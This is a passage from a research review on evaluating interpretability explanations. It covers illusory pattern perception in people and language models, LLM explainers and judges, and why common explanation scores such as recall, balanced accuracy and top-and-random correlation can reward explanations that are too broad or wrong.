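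The 80% came from the easiest version, in which the two new photographs were also at the extremes of the unit's activity. The researchers then repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme photographs, starting with ones from the still very high 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to the level of guessing. Units that people had understood well in the easy version were not necessarily easy to understand with less extreme photographs.

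The researchers concluded that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour from its most extreme examples. The harder version may have been unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at the extreme and something else at lower levels. A separate peak in the unit's activations would have supported this objection, but the researchers found a single peak that tapered off smoothly.

### Do people find learned features clearer than neurons?

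These experiments tested single neurons or channels, but most researchers now study directions learned by a method such as an SAE. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one of the paper's authors rated 162 latents and neurons from a small language model while blinded, scoring 412 ranges of activation. The 14-point rubric covered confidence, specificity, and how well the interpretation fitted both the active tokens and the words that the feature made the model more likely to predict. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis.

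A lax criterion can't easily explain a gap that large, since the same person rated both groups blind and found no interpretation for most neurons. But a single annotator's ratings can't show how well raters agree, and the comparison was with neurons, not random directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a similar comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Manual inspection of 50 randomly chosen latents and 50 randomly chosen neurons found the neurons significantly less interpretable, typically because they were active in several unrelated contexts.

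Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the prediction task to study this question in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people across three experiments, and 392 passed the attention checks. Each person judged either neurons or learned directions from an image network, choosing which of two new images matched nine that strongly activated the neuron or direction. The researchers learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rebuilds a layer's activations from a set of directions, but allows no negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from its layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

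In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed without finding the pattern. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the contrasting ones all show dogs, a participant can pick the new image of a fish without noticing that the neuron responds to scales. For the other two experiments, the researchers chose contrasting images from the same or related categories. They excluded one unit for which this was impossible, and their inspection of the images suggested that the control had only partly worked.

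| Network | Contrasting images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions did better every time, by four to nine points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each average. In the two experiments with similar categories, people found learned directions clearer in deeper layers, but this trend was not statistically significant for neurons. People found ResNet50 easier to interpret than VGG16 when they judged learned directions, but not when they judged neurons.

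This is better evidence than a yes-or-no rating, but it is still more about the images than the network. A method that groups similar activations will tend to produce directions whose top images look alike, just as BERT's closely packed sentences did. Colin and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring how sensitive the network's classifications were to each direction. In ResNet50, they were about as sensitive to the learned directions as to the matching neurons, and in VGG16 they were slightly more sensitive to the learned directions. The learned directions therefore influence the output, but not necessarily because of the pattern people saw.

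None of the prediction experiments included random directions or an untrained network, so they don't show how much of the advantage depends on what a network has learned. Bricken and colleagues did look at SAE latents from a language model whose weights they had shuffled. Many of these latents were active on a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This suggests that people can notice when learning is absent, but it was an informal impression without rubric scores.

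In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a computer measure of image similarity in place of human judges. The measure matched human choices from the 2023 experiment moderately well in a network's early layers. By this measure, directions found by clustering activations were clearer than neurons in a trained network, and the same was true in an untrained network. A direction can therefore score better than neurons without reflecting anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with automated scores for language models.

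## Do language models also find patterns that are not there?

Language models also report patterns in random material, especially when the prompt implies there is one. This matters because language models now write most feature explanations, and the same model or another one usually scores them.

### Rules for random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed five language models the first five numbers of a series and asked each model to explain the regularity in one sentence. The 724 series ranged from simple ones, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, to 100 series of random numbers between 1 and 99.

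All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly, but they usually invented rules for the random ones. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered that each number comes from reversing the digits of the previous one, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. The rule works once, since 54 reversed is 45 and adding 29 gives 74. But 74 reversed is 47, and subtracting 29 gives 18, not 24.

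On average, the models labeled a random series as random only 12.8% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt allowing this answer if the model found no significant regularity, the average rose to 75.8%.

| Model | Called random series random, original prompt | Same, when the prompt allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
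| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

Some of the invented rules did fit. For example, o3 answered that in the sequence 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. Ishikawa and colleagues counted a rule as valid if it did not contradict the five numbers. This test is lenient, because only two of the five numbers are in even positions, and any two numbers differ by some amount.

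The researchers used o3 to check all the answers, including its own. It accepted only 52 of its 100 answers on the random series. About 28 of these 52 were statements that the series was random, so only about 24 of the 72 rules it had proposed passed. o3 could often recognise a bad rule when asked to check it, but it had already offered that rule as an explanation.

Some models gave fewer valid rules when they were allowed to answer "random", but the study's success rates don't show this. Some series followed a rule except for one number, which was off by 1. In one such group, where the gaps between numbers should have grown steadily, o4-mini originally gave a valid rule for 64% of the series. When allowed to answer "random", it did so for 59% of them and gave a valid rule for only 27%. Its success rate still rose from 64% to 86%, because the researchers accepted "random" as a correct answer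 for these series. o3's share of valid rules fell from 64% to 51%, and the other models changed little. Most feature explanations also have exceptions, so an explainer that calls features random too readily would miss useful explanations.

### Prompts that assume a pattern

Prompts often ask a language model to explain a feature's pattern, which implies that there is one, much as experimenters led people to expect faces in noise. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) told GPT-4o to "infer the common characteristic that these tokens collectively suggest" and to go straight to the explanation. *Llama Scope* (2024) had GPT-4o rate each feature from 1 to 5 as well as explain it, so it could answer 1 when it found no discernible pattern. About 10% of the features received a 1.

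Models often accept a false assumption in a question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and agreed more often when the question presupposed the claim more strongly. The researchers read 240 responses that supported false claims, and in 57% of them they found doubts in the model's reasoning.

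Asking a model directly whether a question is sound does not necessarily help. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to questions with a false premise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that methods for getting models to reject more false assumptions also consistently made them worse at answering sound questions, mainly because the models rejected assumptions they could not verify.

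The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model reports a pattern that is not there, even when the model can answer "other". *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) showed small vision models patches of a single colour and asked them to choose between human, animal, cartoon, alien and other. Qwen2-VL called none of the 400 patches human when the prompt gave only these names, but called all of them human when the prompt described the first four as kinds of face and "other" as none of the above. When asked only to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person each time. SmolVLM, another small model, never called a patch human under any of the wordings, so not all models fail this way.

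### Models and people on the same tasks

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks adapted from psychology. About 100 people did each task, and each model did it about 100 times.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about the behaviour of animals in two groups, such as a squirrel sharing his winter nuts or a skunk stealing a berry. They then chose which group to take a teammate from. The larger group had 18 good statements out of 26 and the smaller had nine out of 13, or 69% in both cases. In the second task, they chose between two companies, one with 16 favourable statements out of 24 and the other with eight out of 12. In the third, they read two stories and rated how likely two events were to be connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain".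 One story was a version of the missed promotion story from Whitson and Galinsky's research on control.

| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the company with fewer statements | Average connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.3 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.2 |
| Neutral answer, according to the study | 50% | 50% | 4.0 |

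Mai and colleagues concluded that most models see illusory patterns more strongly than people do. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Without such reasoning, the models' average rate of choosing the smaller group was 31 percentage points below the human rate, and reasoning reduced that gap to 20 points. For companies, the gap shrank from nine points to six. Without reasoning, the models' connection ratings were 24% higher than people's, compared with 11% higher with it.

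Controls with four of the models helped rule out some other explanations. When both options had the same number of statements and the same share of good ones, the models' choices were mostly close to even, so their choices were not simply due to a name or a particular statement. When only the share of good statements differed, they usually chose the better option. But when the larger group had a slightly lower share of good statements (67% against 69%), all four models still preferred it. The story ratings also followed the evidence. They fell to about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to between 6.6 and 7.0 when the story included direct evidence for one.

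It can be sensible, however, to choose the option with more evidence behind it. A cautious participant might start by assuming that good and bad behaviour are equally common, and give this assumption as much weight as five good and five bad statements about each group. The estimated share of good behaviour would then be

larger group: (18 + 5) / (26 + 10) ≈ 64%

smaller group: (9 + 5) / (13 + 10) ≈ 61%

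This participant should choose the larger group every time, even though the difference is small. The same assumption still slightly favours the larger group (62% to 61%) in the control where its share of good statements was lower. The models may therefore be consistently choosing the safer bet, with no illusion about how the groups behave.

The stories have no known right answer either. In one, the owners of three rival construction companies stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies then raise their prices drastically. A reader who suspects price-fixing may be right to give a rating above 4.

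In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used a task with a clearer answer. They gave three models 1,000 lists of patients who had recovered equally often with and without a treatment, and asked them to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 0, but the average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would raise the averages somewhat, but this can hardly explain an average of 76. The study had no human comparison group.

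A more recent model did better when it could analyse the data with code. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. They asked each question 100 times with the real data and 100 times after shuffling every column to destroy any relationship. On five datasets, the model's answers leaned clearly towards "yes" with the real data and overlapped little with its answers on shuffled data. On five others, its answers leaned towards "no". On the last, they leaned towards "yes", but the answers on real and shuffled data overlapped too much for the researchers to trust the conclusion. The model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its conclusions were.

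None of these tasks involves finding a theme in unrelated passages, which is what an explainer does when a feature has no meaning. An explainer also has no standard statistical test to run on a theme it has just generated.

### Plausible explanations make judges more lenient

A rater who sees a proposed explanation may approve it because it sounds reasonable. Cai, Wang and colleagues tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), using 14 models that process both images and text. The models judged 180 answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and 96 of the answers were wrong. Each model judged the same answers without an explanation, with a short justification, and with step-by-step reasoning that supported the answer.

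The table shows the average rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 58% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Short justification | 87% | 70% | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88% | 71% | 0.6 | −0.9 |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues found a clear shift in the average criterion but no clear change in sensitivity. Illusory faces had a similar effect on people's memory for pictures. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, since it fell by less than two percentage points.

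The explanations swayed judges even when they had seemed certain. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when shown without an explanation, once a plausible one was added. Generic text with no specifics about the answer made judges slightly stricter, which suggests that the supporting content matters more than the presence of an explanation. Telling judges to be conservative helped only some models.

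Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted the effect in the main test, although explanations did sway Luna on a second set of images. These are among the newest models in this research, which does not cover the strongest models of late 2026. Assuming that those models are immune would be risky. GPT-5.2 chose between companies slightly more evenly than people did, but it rated the connections in Mai's stories much higher than people or GPT-3.5 did.

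Cai's judges checked answers against images, but a model that checks a proposed label against a feature's top example passages does a similar task, and a plausible label could make it more lenient in the same way.

### Explainers given random examples

The most direct test would be to give a language model randomly chosen passages and count how often it still found a theme. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close. GPT-4o explained neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that processes images and text, using five examples per neuron. The examples came either from the 20 that activated the neuron most or at random from 23,000 image-text pairs. The researchers measured how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity on other top examples.

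| Type of neuron | Score from top examples | Score from random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Responds mainly to images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Responds mainly to text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Responds to both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

Explanations from random examples scored 62% to 88% as high as those from top examples. However, GPT-4o was apparently still given the neuron's activity on each part of the random examples, so they contained real information. All the scores were also low, which leaves little room for top examples to show an advantage. The results therefore do not mean that most of what GPT-4o described was not there.

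A cleaner test would remove that information by marking tokens at random in unrelated passages. It would use the same prompt with and without the option to answer "no pattern", and include real features to measure misses as well as false alarms. Researchers do not seem to have published such a test for explainers.

An explainer's invented theme does less harm if the scorer detects it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explanations written for a noise control scored poorly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that one scorer's predictions correlated with features' real activations at 0.331 on average when it used the right explanations, but at only 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. A scorer that has to predict activations on new text can therefore expose a bad explanation that sounds plausible.

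### When the explainer and scorer share associations

The scorer is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the explainer. Many studies use one model for both jobs. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used GPT-4o mini both to write and to score explanations, and the study of attention with the leading prompt used GPT-4o for both.

The risk is easiest to calculate when both models simply judge whether passages share a pattern. If each reports one in a proportion p of random sets, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both will report one in

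p² + ρp(1 − p)

of the sets. With p = 1/3, about the rate at which Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random sentences, the result is 11% if the errors are independent, 22% if ρ is 0.5 and 33% if the two always make the same mistakes. In the last case the second model adds no protection at all. Two copies of one model may be closer to that case than two people are, because they learned their associations from the same text in the same training run.

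Prediction tests offer more protection, since a shared false theme will not usually predict a feature's activity on new passages. But a scorer may still use knowledge that is not in the explanation. For example, the invented explanation "deadlines for payment" does not include the word "by". A person reading it might expect the latent to be active on the date or the amount, while a copy of the explainer might correctly choose "by" because it would have described activity on that word in the same way. The explanation would then get a high score even though a person could not tell from it where the latent is active. The shared association helps prediction here, and may often do so, because the network under study probably learned from similar text.

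*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, that ties the two roles together more closely. One model turns an activation into a text description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and they train together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. This goal alone does not require the second model to use the words the way a person would understand them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that descriptions of activations can also reflect information already in the describing model.

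Nobody appears to have directly measured how much a shared model inflates explanation scores. Cai's experiment offers indirect evidence, because GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers in the main test and was also one of the judges. Without explanations, it rejected 18% of its own wrong answers, the lowest rate of the 14 judges, whose average was 42%. But it also rejected only 7% of its correct answers, and its d′ of about 0.5 was typical, so it was lenient but not unusually bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

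Choosing a scorer from another company may not solve the problem. Judges rejected wrong answers less often after reading a model's justifications, by 12.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4 mini wrote them and 12.4 when Gemini 3 Flash did. The judges most swayed by one model's justifications also tended to be the most swayed by the other's (rank correlation 0.90).

Repeating the explanation step can also give false reassurance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a feature in the small language model Pythia-160M that an explainer labelled five times, each from a separate sample of text. The labels were similar, mostly some version of formal or technical writing, but their detection scores were only 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing would give about 0.50.

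Human reviewers can also pick up a model's associations. Mai and colleagues sorted SAE features from their experiment into categories such as "negative behaviours". GPT-4o suggested a category for each feature, and two human experts saw the suggestion before choosing their own. The experts agreed on 84% of the features, but some of that agreement may have come from seeing the same suggestions.

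## What does a high explanation score measure?

A high explanation score shows that an explanation predicted a feature's activity on the inputs in one test. Even a scorer that makes no mistakes can give a poor explanation a high score, because the score also depends on the inputs and formula the researchers chose. Many common choices barely penalise an explanation for being too broad.

### One notation for all the ratings

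Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluations from 19 earlier studies have the same form, although they look very different. Suppose a test has n inputs. The activation vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists how active the feature is on each input. The concept vector c = (c₁, …, cₙ) lists whether the explanation applies to each input, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and sometimes a value in between. Human raters, a language model or a labelled dataset can supply c. The explanation score is a function of the two vectors, s(a, c).

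Many of these functions need yes-or-no activations, so researchers pick a threshold, such as the top 5%, and treat everything above it as active. Every input then belongs to one of the four areas in the earlier diagram. The explanation applies and the feature is active in A, only the explanation applies in B, only the feature is active in C, and neither is true in D. If the letters stand for the number of inputs in each area, then

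recall = A / (A + C)

precision = A / (A + B)

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

intersection over union (IoU) = A / (A + B + C)

balanced accuracy = ½ [A / (A + C) + D / (B + D)]

Recall, known as the hit rate in signal detection theory, is the share of active inputs that the explanation covers. Precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the feature. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and IoU ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the rate of correct rejections. Some papers swap the names "recall" and "precision" because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept, rather than the explanation as a prediction about the feature.

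Correlation doesn't need a threshold:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / [n σ(a) σ(c)]

Here ā and c̄ are the averages of the two vectors, and σ is the standard deviation.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with an imaginary neuron that is active only on pets. The six test pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The paper gives the recall, precision and IoU of four explanations, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

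| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the explanation applies to every picture, so c does not vary.

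When researchers ask people whether a feature's top-activating examples fit an explanation, they measure only recall. The raters see only active inputs, so their answers can't depend on B or D, and an explanation as broad as "animal" gets a perfect score, as in the Barnum effect. The method is popular partly because raters need to look at only a handful of inputs, whereas most other scores require values of c for inputs of every kind.

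### Testing the scores

A useful score should fall when an explanation gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores by taking a concept vector that matched a neuron well and damaging it. In the missing-labels test, they changed each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron active on all cats. In the extra-labels test, they changed 0s to 1s at random until there were about twice as many 1s, which imitates an explanation that is too general.

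They then counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall this far more than 90% of the time in both tests, and had to do so both on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Only five passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds. The table shows how often some of the scores fell on real neurons.

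| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, representative inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

Most of the failures happen because features are rarely active. Suppose that a feature is active on a fraction γ of the n inputs and that the explanation matches it perfectly, so A = γn while B and C are 0. Doubling the labels at random leaves A unchanged and raises B to γn. Precision then falls from 1 to 1/2 and F1 from 1 to 2/3, however rare the feature is. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the explanation gets right, falls by only γ. Balanced accuracy falls by

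γ / [2(1 − γ)]

because its formula divides the new errors by the number of inactive inputs, which is huge. For a feature that is active on one input in 1,000, balanced accuracy drops by just 0.0005, although half of the inputs the explanation covers are now wrong.

Random extra labels might not closely resemble a real category that is too broad, so for an image classifier, the researchers also replaced each concept with the next broader one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of the neurons, compared with none when the extra labels were random. This was still far too few to pass, whereas F1 and correlation fell for nearly all of the neurons.

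Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a score is good, so the researchers also tested the scores on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct neuron-explanation pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation had the highest average at 0.88, followed by F1 at 0.81, while recall averaged 0.67. When half of the inputs came from the top activations, correlation scored only 0.66. Output neurons may differ from the hidden features that most researchers want to explain, so this comparison of scores is less certain than the failures in the label tests.

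Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, but it is sensitive to adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations. This shift doesn't really change what the neuron tracks, yet in one network it made cosine similarity almost useless for finding the right explanation. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the averages first.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues used correlation as the score in 2023 when they had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2, so their scores should have been fairly trustworthy, but their choice of passages was a weak point. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 50,000 passages and drew the examples for each explanation from the 20 that activated the neuron most. They gave GPT-4 the activation of each token in these examples, and used the activations it later predicted from its explanation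 as c.

A neuron is inactive on most text, so a few random passages may contain no activity to predict. The researchers therefore used top-and-random sampling, which mixes top-activating passages with random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score came from ten passages, five of each kind.

Their example of what can go wrong is a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the error, and such a passage will not be among the neuron's top examples unless it also mentions 2000. If a fraction p of all passages would expose the error, the chance that at least one of m random passages does so is

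1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With five random passages and p = 0.001, this probability is about 0.5%, so the faulty explanation will almost always get the same score as a correct one. The formula also explains why top-and-random correlation fails the extra-labels test, where Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. It predicts that the score will fall 93%, 22% and 2.5% of the time when wrong labels cover 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the inputs, respectively. In their simulations, the score fell 93%, 23% and 3% of the time.

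To measure how much this mattered in practice, Huang and colleagues then randomly sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% of GPT-2's neurons. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and use each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

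On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations contained some information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00. But within this group, the original scores did not predict which explanations had higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

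Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, while OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 meant an explanation covered most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Counting weak activations made the test stricter and may explain some of the low recall, but it can't explain the low precision, because a higher threshold would have made even fewer of the sentences count as active.

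*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score across all the neurons was only 0.15 and that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too general. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain by repeatedly writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to match the simulated activations. In one layer, this raised the average top-and-random score from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht. The adjusted directions may have had simpler meanings, but the procedure would also favor a direction whose errors rarely appear in the sample, and the score alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

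### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argued that predicting exact activations matters less for SAE latents, which are inactive nearly all the time, and that an explanation should instead help a scorer tell passages that activate the latent from those that do not. They tested each latent on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, taking ten from each tenth of the activation distribution so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

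In both detection and fuzzing, the scorer receives the explanation and five shuffled passages at a time, and labels each passage 1 or 0. In detection, a 1 means that the passage fits the explanation, while in fuzzing it means that every marked token fits. The incorrect items in fuzzing have marks on tokens where the latent is inactive. The score is the share of correct labels, so guessing gives about 0.5.

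Including weak activations can reveal that an explanation is too narrow. One latent was active on "buffer" and also on "buff", "buffs" and the name Buffy. An explanation based only on top examples described buffers as things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 on detection. An explanation based on examples from the whole range of activation also mentioned the other words, and scored 0.93.

The three procedures can give very different scores to the same explanation because each gives the scorer a different task. One explanation, for a latent in the language model Gemma 2 9B, described verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the scorer saw "is" marked and recognised a linking verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs are so common and the explanation did not identify the contexts that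 activate the latent.

Fuzzing can also hide uncertainty about where a latent is active. Another explanation, about web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked pieces of links from marked pieces of other text. In simulation, it had to work out which part of the link would activate the latent, and the explanation did not help with that. Detection doesn't require the scorer to identify the token, so an explanation can score well if it names the right kind of passage, even if it names the wrong word in it.

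Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. But inactive passages chosen at random make both detection and fuzzing too easy, and comparing the two scores will not reveal this. If a latent is active on an uncommon word only in legal contracts, few random passages will contain the word, so an explanation that mentions the word but not the contracts can score well on both.

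### Rare features in balanced tests

Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages also misrepresent how well an explanation would perform on ordinary text. Suppose an explanation covers 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 10% of those that do not. On a test with 100 passages of each kind, the scorer gets 90 of each right, for a score of 0.90.

Now suppose that somebody uses the explanation on a million passages and that the latent is active on one in 1,000. Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of their data, so this is not an extreme case. The explanation covers 900 of the 1,000 active passages. It also covers 10% of the 999,000 inactive ones, or 99,900. Its precision is

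900 / (900 + 99,900) ≈ 0.009

so the latent is active on less than 1% of the passages that the explanation picks out.

| Score | Balanced test | A million passages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| IoU | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The table shows that choosing a formula that passed the label tests is not enough. F1 and correlation expose the problem on representative text, but on the balanced test their scores look almost as good as the accuracy score.

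In principle, researchers can correct for this by weighting each test passage by the number of passages it represents. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this would also correct top-and-random sampling. In the example, each inactive passage would count 999 times as much as each active one, which gives the right precision of 0.009. But the result then depends heavily on a few passages. If the scorer had made no false alarms among the 100 inactive passages, the estimated precision would be 100%. A single false alarm would lower it to 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8%. A reliable estimate for a rare latent therefore requires thousands of inactive passages or some way of finding the false alarms directly.

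*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, has an even smaller test for each latent. GPT-4o mini writes an explanation and then predicts which of 14 passages will activate the latent. Ten passages are random, two are top examples, and two are sampled in a way that favours stronger activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the score as the share of correct predictions. If the ten random passages are all inactive, a scorer that always predicts "inactive" gets 10/14, or 0.71, without using the explanation. One that predicts "active" only for the two top examples gets 12/14, or 0.86.

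The benchmark averages results over 1,000 latents, so it is better suited to comparing whole SAEs than to judging a single explanation. But a higher average is only a weak sign that an SAE will be useful for steering a model. Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 (Kendall's tau) between this score and steering performance.

### Looking for false alarms

The most direct way to find false alarms is to test inputs chosen to fit the explanation. Huang and colleagues generated such sentences, which let them measure precision without searching through a vast number of inactive passages. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision measured this way with recall from human ratings of top-activating examples to calculate F1. As of 2025, they knew of no human study that had used any score that passes their tests.

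Generated inputs introduce their own bias if researchers use them carelessly. Suppose researchers generate pictures of dogs for a neuron labelled "dog" and compare them with an existing collection of pictures, which they treat as containing no dogs. Some pictures in the collection will show dogs, so they will be missing the "dog" label. Researchers who work this way often choose scores that are insensitive to missing labels, and these scores favour explanations that are too specific. Having a model check each picture for the concept would avoid the problem.

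Generated text can also improve an explanation before anyone scores it. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising each explanation based on how the neuron responded. Paulo and colleagues propose taking harder inactive passages from latents with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish a latent from others like it.

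Other researchers have tried to remove the language model judge. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, written by GPT-4.1. Its score for an SAE rises if some latent responds very differently to the two stories in a pair, and if some latent responds to a subject very differently from how it responds on average. This method makes results easier to reproduce, but it rates the SAE without checking whether any explanation is correct. The researchers validated the score by comparing it with SAEBench, and found a rank correlation of 0.71 after tuning one setting to maximise that agreement. This is good evidence that the two scores rank SAEs similarly, but if SAEBench rewards the wrong thing, CE-Bench may too.

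Rewording the passages is another way to expose false alarms. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active for each token. For rare latents, which they defined as active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the chance of staying active fell from 65% to 59% as the SAEs got larger and allowed more latents to be active at once. For common latents, it fell only from nearly 100% to 96%. In further experiments, the number of active latents mattered much more than the size of the SAE. Raising that number from 32 to 128 lowered the chance for rare latents from 65% to 50%.

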